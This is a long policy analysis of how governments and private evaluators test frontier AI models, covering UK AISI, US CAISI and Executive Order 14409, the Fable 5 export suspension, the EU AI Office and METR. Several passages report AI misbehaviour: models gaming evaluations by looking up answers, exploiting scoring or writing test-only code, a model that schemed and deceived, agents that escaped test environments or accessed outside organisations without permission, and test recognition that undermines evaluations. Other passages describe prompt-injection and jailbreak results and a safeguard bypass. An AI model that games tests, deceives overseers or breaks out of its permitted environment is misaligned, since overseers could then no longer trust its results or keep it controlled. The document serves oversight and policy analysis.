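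Testers have several partial remedies. They can make a test look more like ordinary work, or compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, although this comparison fails if the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Suppressing test recognition inside the model, as Anthropic did, is more direct, but it requires access to its internal workings, which an outsider using an ordinary interface doesn't have. Developers could also let outsiders study records of real use, with customers' details removed, which would be the closest equivalent to West Virginia's road tests. In December AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

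### Would a legal power have helped?

AISI is good evidence that a government can hire people with the expertise to evaluate frontier models, even at a fraction of what the companies pay. Its staff have found flaws that developers missed, and their tests of Mythos showed outsiders which fears about it had support. Few of the other regulators described so far had comparable skill.

AISI's legal position is closer to the voluntary SEC programme that supervised Bear Stearns. Firms could leave that programme if they disliked the supervision. Companies may hand over a model earlier, and discuss its faults more openly, if the tester can't use what it learns to block a release. AISI has also been able to start work without waiting for Parliament to define a frontier model. But a voluntary arrangement also lets a company withhold the model that most needs testing.

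A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and large companies would have a reason to comply because they want British customers. The law would have had less effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations, and it couldn't force an American company to defy its own government. Britain would probably need an agreement with Washington as well as a law to cover models made abroad.

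More expertise would not have solved this problem. During those 17 days AISI had the same researchers, computers and tests as before, but no assurance that it would see the next OpenAI or Anthropic model before the public did.

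## The United States: from CAISI to classified tests

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold new models from AISI so that American agencies could test them first. A year earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office that published some of its findings, would have done that testing. By September, the National Security Agency (NSA) led the testing, under rules that the government would not publish.

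CAISI belongs to NIST, the agency that ran the encryption contests. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. At the time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

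The office's mission changed with its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones, opposes burdensome foreign regulation and promotes American dominance of international standards. Its latest name follows the government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", described in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

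### Agreements, money and staff

Developers work with CAISI voluntarily, as they do with AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to provide major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

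The May agreements let CAISI test models in classified settings and with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Testing with reduced safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, is valuable because a refusal shows little about what a model could do for someone who got past it.

CAISI has little money. The Institute for Progress puts its funding at about $15 million a year, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The institute estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. It assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

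The institute was arguing for a bigger CAISI, so its top figure may be too high. But the administration requested only $27 million for 2027, close to the cost of the minimal version. As of 30 September 2026, none of the six teams described in NIST's *Careers at CAISI* was hiring.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It tested them on 19 sets of tests. Some of the tests were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

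The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was larger. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that a model would read while working for a user. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow them, and in the simulation it sent phishing emails and ran malware. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

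Eric Hartford, a developer of openly available models, called the report a political attack and pointed out that it had found no backdoor or spying in DeepSeek's models. CAISI's mission gives some grounds for suspicion, and Lutnick announced the results as proof that American AI dominates. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models cost more to use also looks selective, because it rests on one American model that reached similar performance for 35% less and doesn't show whether the other three were cheaper. The jailbreak figure may also matter less than it seems, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to drop its refusals.

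Anyone can also download DeepSeek's models and repeat the public tests, so someone would probably have soon exposed a false result. This makes the evaluation more credible than CAISI's mission alone would suggest. Outsiders can't repeat tests on an unreleased American model.

### Models that cheat

A test score can also be wrong because the model cheated. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post by CAISI staff, describes cases they found in the logs of their own tests. Some models looked up published solutions to hacking exercises on the internet. Others exploited the scoring. In a task meant to show whether a model could use a particular software flaw, for example, a model could get credit by crashing the server with a flood of traffic. On programming tasks, models copied the fix from a newer version of the code or wrote code that worked only for the test.

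Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so a regulator that relies on the score may restrict the model unnecessarily. CAISI could catch these cases because it had the full logs. Cheating can't be detected from the final score alone, which is a practical reason to let a second evaluator read the logs of a secret test.

### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He held the post for four days, according to an August letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026). MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

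Mitchell's sources said Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but didn't explain why.

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge found that designation "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). So if the *Post* was right, the administration may have acted more out of hostility to the company than worry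 about bias.

Two of the five developers with agreements were Burns's former employers, though, so bias would have been a reasonable worry, as it was with the SEC's accountants. He could have sold any shares and stayed out of Anthropic's cases. But Anthropic's Mythos was the model that most alarmed officials that spring, so a director who couldn't work on it would have missed much of the job, as ARIA's chair would have.

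Excluding people with such ties also makes it harder to hire experts, because few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. Burns's removal gave others at Anthropic a reason not to apply. Conflicts of interest are easier to manage among staff than in a director, since CAISI can assign a former Anthropic researcher to a Google model and have someone else check the result. A director doesn't need to have built a model if the staff have, but CAISI has only about 40 people, which makes it hard to keep each of them from evaluating a former employer's models.

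Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Khanna cites reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. The Commerce Department confirmed only that he was stepping down.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Between Fall's arrival and his departure, the White House gave the central role in testing to other agencies. President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order lays out this process:

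1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop classified tests of how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
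4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other early user gets the model.
5. The developer and the government together choose those early users, or "trusted partners", so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days rather than 30. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

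The order covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. It doesn't mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult several officials, including NIST's director.

Of the three lead agencies, the Treasury has no obvious expertise in testing AI models. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the third, the NSA, the only federal agency with the skill and the people to test the top models for dangerous weaknesses. That seems unfair to CAISI but is probably right about scale.

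The NSA also has interests of its own, as it did when it advised NIST on encryption. It breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that finds software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. Mitchell cites a report that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April. A large user of a model might be slow to report the model's faults, or might prefer that fewer people had access to it.

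### Did CAISI have to stop publishing?

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal* article, which relied on unnamed sources and identified the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

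On 26 June the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about the reported instruction. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His letter shows that a member of the president's party took the report seriously, but it doesn't confirm that the instruction existed.

If there was a ban, it was not complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report. In July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. They found that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda, even though the administration's own plan had asked for them. He also cited reports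 that CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with developers.

These examples fit a rule that allowed reports on Chinese models' skills and security but not on American models. They would also fit a short pause that had ended by July.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Three days later, the company received a letter from Lutnick.

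The letter required a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it, including those in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would have had to apply for individual licences and faced penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in the 90 minutes it reportedly had, so it cut off everyone.

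The government never published the letter or its reasons, though an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The likely legal basis was a 2018 export law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often used it to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never before applied it to every foreigner.

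The evidence came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Its researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the findings shortly before the letter went out. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

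Anthropic said at the time that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. After two weeks of checking, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight older or rival models it tried could also write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the report and could run the same models, so a false result would be easy to refute. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in the report as nothing new.

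A defender of the order could say that officials were worried about what the next bypass might expose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Amazon had got around the safeguards within three days, so a short halt to find out how far the method went would have been cautious but not absurd. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. If that was the real reason for the order, the seriousness of Amazon's bypass hardly mattered.

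The government also had a chance to test the safeguards before the release. Anthropic says that American officials, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours testing them without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. According to Axios, the administration asked Anthropic to delay the release, and the company refused. So either the government's tests had not settled the question, or the people who ordered the suspension did not rely on them.

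To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the executive order had said it did not authorise any requirement for approval.

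CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public learned their opinion from an announcement by Anthropic, the company under evaluation. CAISI may well have said exactly that, but a reader can't see what it tried or how often its attempts failed.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. This help is useful to an office with $15 million a year, but it also makes the office more dependent on a company whose products it has to judge.

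Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law set out a fair and transparent process.

### The unpublished framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for a framework. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing had just become a practical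 one because AISI had gone 17 days without assured access.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) sought the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified tests or the threshold. It argued that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company excluded from early access can't find out why.

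On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The list that came with the reply, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, material protected by another law, and privileged discussions within the government.

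Two of these claims are hard to reconcile with what was already known. An official had called the framework unclassified, and Protect Democracy says the government had shared it with selected AI companies, so it was not a purely internal discussion. The government may have good explanations. For instance, the document might contain a classified passage, but the government also said it could not separate out any part for release.

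Little is known publicly about how the system works, and most of it comes from anonymous officials. In August the NSA's deputy director said publicly that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA sometimes slowed the release of models and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several. He also reported that developers had been asked to pause research that might break widely used encryption. The NSA denied that it was holding AI back, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The agency would not say whether it had asked for the pause, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

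VandeHei thought the secret arrangement looked like smart, proactive thinking. It may be, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government stopped the right models, or how it came to reject any under a voluntary scheme.

### What has to stay secret

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. A realistic hacking test might use a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would help attackers. Test questions can also reveal what the government knows about a weapon.

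Developers could also train against published tests. A developer might want a lower score, because a covered model can face a month's delay. Suppose the test has 100 tasks, a model can do half of them, and the threshold is 45. If the developer learned 30 of the tasks and trained the model to fail them, the model would pass only about half of the other 70. It would score about 35 and escape review, although it would be just as dangerous.

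These arguments apply to the questions, the model's answers and perhaps the threshold, but not to the rules for choosing trusted partners, the names of the agencies involved, the number of models tested, or the general reason for a decision. In December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were not affected, which users can act on without knowing the mathematics.

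The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to get outside review without publishing the tests. It argues that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. A centre would assess the model, and the agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

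This would avoid the problem with Infineon's laboratories, which the chipmaker paid. But the reviewing laboratories would answer to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the developers, but much less independent of the agency whose work they were checking. Another federal department could pay for the reviews instead, or Congress could have the laboratories report to it directly.

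A second assessment is also difficult because it has to fit into the same 30 days. The laboratory could work alongside the NSA and check only some of the tasks, with access to the full logs to spot cheating. It would also need people who know how to get the best performance from a frontier model, and they are as hard for a laboratory to hire as for CAISI.

Under the proposal, the public would still have to trust people with security clearances, as it had to with the Skipjack review. The government could make that easier by publishing each year how many models the laboratory had assessed and how often it had disagreed with the NSA.

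## The European AI Office and private evaluators

The European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand access to a developer's model, a power that AISI and CAISI lack. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. However, the Office has to buy in some of the expertise it needs to use that access. Private evaluators have the expertise, but they see only what a developer agrees to show them.

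### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. A model normally counts as one of these if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Office can enforce these duties in stages:

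1. It can order a developer to hand over documents and answer questions.
2. If the answers aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This access can extend to source code, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
3. It can require the developer to fix a problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with sales of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

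These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the original law had scheduled. Amendments earlier that year postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not these powers. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

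The AI Office can now make the kind of threat that got a confession out of Volkswagen.

### Buying in skill

In 2025 the Office had about 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy officials and technical specialists. It hired many of the specialists on temporary contracts, and their EU pay scales start well below AISI's maximum salary of £145,000.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model and help test it. Panel members must be independent of the developers, which rules out many of the people who have built a frontier model. In 2025 the Office invited bids for technical help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. It offered about €9 million for this work, roughly what AISI spends every six weeks.

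The AI Office needs some expertise of its own to hire outside evaluators well. If a contractor reports that a model could not complete an attack, the Office has to judge whether the contractor tried hard enough. A few strong testers on its staff could check by repeating a sample of the work. Without them, the Office would be like Goldman's novice, with only one expert to listen to.

Contractors may also depend on the companies they help investigate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives the Office technical assistance and relies on developers for access to their models. This access keeps METR's knowledge current, but a developer might stop cooperating with an evaluator that had helped the Office build a case against that developer.

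Campaigners have already complained about industry ties among the Commission's advisers. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised the Commission for hiring consultancies with business links to large technology companies to help with a code of practice under the Act. Four civil society organisations later complained about a possible conflict of interest in the appointment of a special envoy for industrial AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). Neither case concerned the people who test models.

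Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, is more worried about definitions. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Suppose two companies both report that a model failed to plan an attack, but one ran the test ten times and the other a thousand. The Office can't compare the results unless it knows how many attempts each made. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, under which developers would have to disclose what they chose but would remain free to choose it.

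### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

By October the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). AISI could have asked for more but had no power to require it.

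It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers a model that escapes during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to be sealed off but reached a real company fits neither category well. If the Act is read narrowly, the Office might be unable to act on a dangerous model until its developer started selling it, even if the developer's staff had been using it for months.

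*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The enforcement reported so far has consisted of questions, and outsiders have no evidence yet of how well the Office can test a frontier model.

### How private evaluators get access

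METR says that developers have given it access and free tokens, and that it has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies on donations and took no payment for the Anthropic work described below.

Apollo Research, which helped OpenAI reduce covert actions in its o3 model, also tests models before release. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published that advice when it released a later version. In early 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without far more work. An evaluator whose income depended on issuing certificates might have been less willing to admit this.

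The access varies a lot, as three of METR's projects in 2026 illustrate.

| Project | What METR could examine | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | The model through a standard interface for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit METR's summary |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their best internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about use and monitoring | Redact private information, or withdraw without anyone announcing it |
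| Pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models, and about 15 interviews | Decline requests and redact private information |

METR wrote the first draft of its summary for the release of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off (METR, 2026). METR had more editorial freedom in the pilot because the companies had no right to approve its public report.

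METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations affected the pilot. METR set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. Because companies could withdraw silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

METR does criticise the companies it depends on. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. METR and another group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks looking for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, a problem Roche also had with Infineon's corrected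 chip.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its most ambitious project, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can write tests or laws for them.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and how employees used AI. They did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer to let them.

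Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

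METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on this. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and may then find that the idea didn't work.

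Anthropic could redact private information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it could not change METR's conclusions. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, possible bottlenecks and forecasts. The report quotes Anthropic's reason, that these details "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

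### Relying on hidden evidence

The redacted evidence didn't narrow the main estimate much. The published analysis supports anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR, which saw everything, still thought 1.3 to 3 was possible. Readers depend far more on the redacted evidence for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, and for any view of whether the acceleration will continue.

Readers must also trust Anthropic, because METR got the scores of unreleased models from the company. This resembles backtesting, where the bank supplies both numbers. It's hard to guess which way Anthropic would want to skew the result, because fast progress appeals to investors but also brings the company closer to the thresholds in its own safety policy.

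There are some reasons to believe METR. It told readers where redactions affected its findings. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team had not expected much acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm what it already believed. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

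METR's access also corrected a misleading impression. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

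A sceptic could object that METR is too close to the people it assesses. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Kwak would call these social ties a risk of cultural capture. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. These objections are reasonable, but the OCC had both many staff and authority at JPMorgan and still missed the London Whale's losses.

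Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for people who think AI is already advancing too quickly, but it will be weaker in a year or two, when much of the information is out of date. Anthropic could agree to publish the evidence after a fixed delay unless it can justify keeping it secret, as with the temporary limits on American satellites. A second evaluator could also read the full version now. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

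### Making outside assessment a duty

Anthropic could end an arrangement like this at any time, but in October it extended METR's access. It promised a METR team "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consultancy and one of its business partners. Several developers have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

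Legislators have proposed several ways to make assessment more than a favour.

| Proposal | Who would assess the developer | Would developers have to take part? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | An independent auditor, every year | Yes, but the governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 813 (2025) | Private bodies approved by the state | No, but those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits |
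| Federal bill from senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | The Energy Department, before release | Yes |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Only if they sign the code |

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU code, which most large developers have signed, goes further. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless their model is no riskier than one already assessed, or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

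In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

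According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed a stricter option, placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The teams would have the legal authority that METR lacks, but the AI Office would have to find people to staff them.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

The best argument for licensing evaluators is that outsiders are bad at recognising expertise, as Collins's experiment suggested. A licensing body could examine evaluators' past work, including confidential work, and punish those that hide conflicts of interest. If assessment became compulsory, the body could also stop developers from hiring the least demanding evaluator.

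Voluntary standards already exist, but they have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of private evaluators, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent assessments. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. METR went beyond the standard by disclosing a colleague's job offer from Anthropic.

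The argument against licensing is that nobody yet knows what a good evaluation looks like in enough detail to write it into a rule. A licence based on today's methods could turn evaluation into a checklist. Accredited laboratories passed Infineon's flawed chips for 14 years. Few organisations can do the work, so a demanding licence might leave only two or three, which would be hard to punish because nobody could replace them. A government could also use licences to exclude evaluators it disliked, a plausible worry in the United States after the White House's treatment of Collin Burns.

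Licensing evaluation methods seems premature, but rules on conflicts of interest don't have to wait. A regulator doesn't need to know how to test a model to check who pays an evaluator, who has offered its staff jobs, and whether its donors own shares in the developer. It could require evaluators to register and disclose this information now, and add tests of competence once specialists agree on what to test.

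### Who should choose and pay?

When developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators have the same incentive that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient. Donor funding avoids that problem, but donors may have interests of their own. A third option would be to charge every frontier developer and have a regulator assign evaluators, who could be paid from the common fund.

The cost would be small. At the $350,000 per employee that the Institute for Progress assumed for CAISI, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would have cost about $185,000. Four such assessments a year at each of five developers would cost less than $4 million. Frontier evaluators may cost more, but these companies could easily afford several times as much.

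Independent funding wouldn't be enough by itself, because Anthropic's influence over METR comes from controlling access. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Even an evaluator chosen by a regulator and paid from a common fund would have to please the developer if the developer could turn it away. The evaluator would need a legal right to enter, to see specified records and to report what the developer had refused to show. The regulator, not the developer, should make the final decision on redactions, though it would need enough expertise to recognise a genuine trade secret.

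The AI Office may be the first regulator to work out rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The proposed questions include who could grade the evaluators, when a developer may redact their findings, and whether individual evaluators should rotate between companies or observe a cooling-off period.
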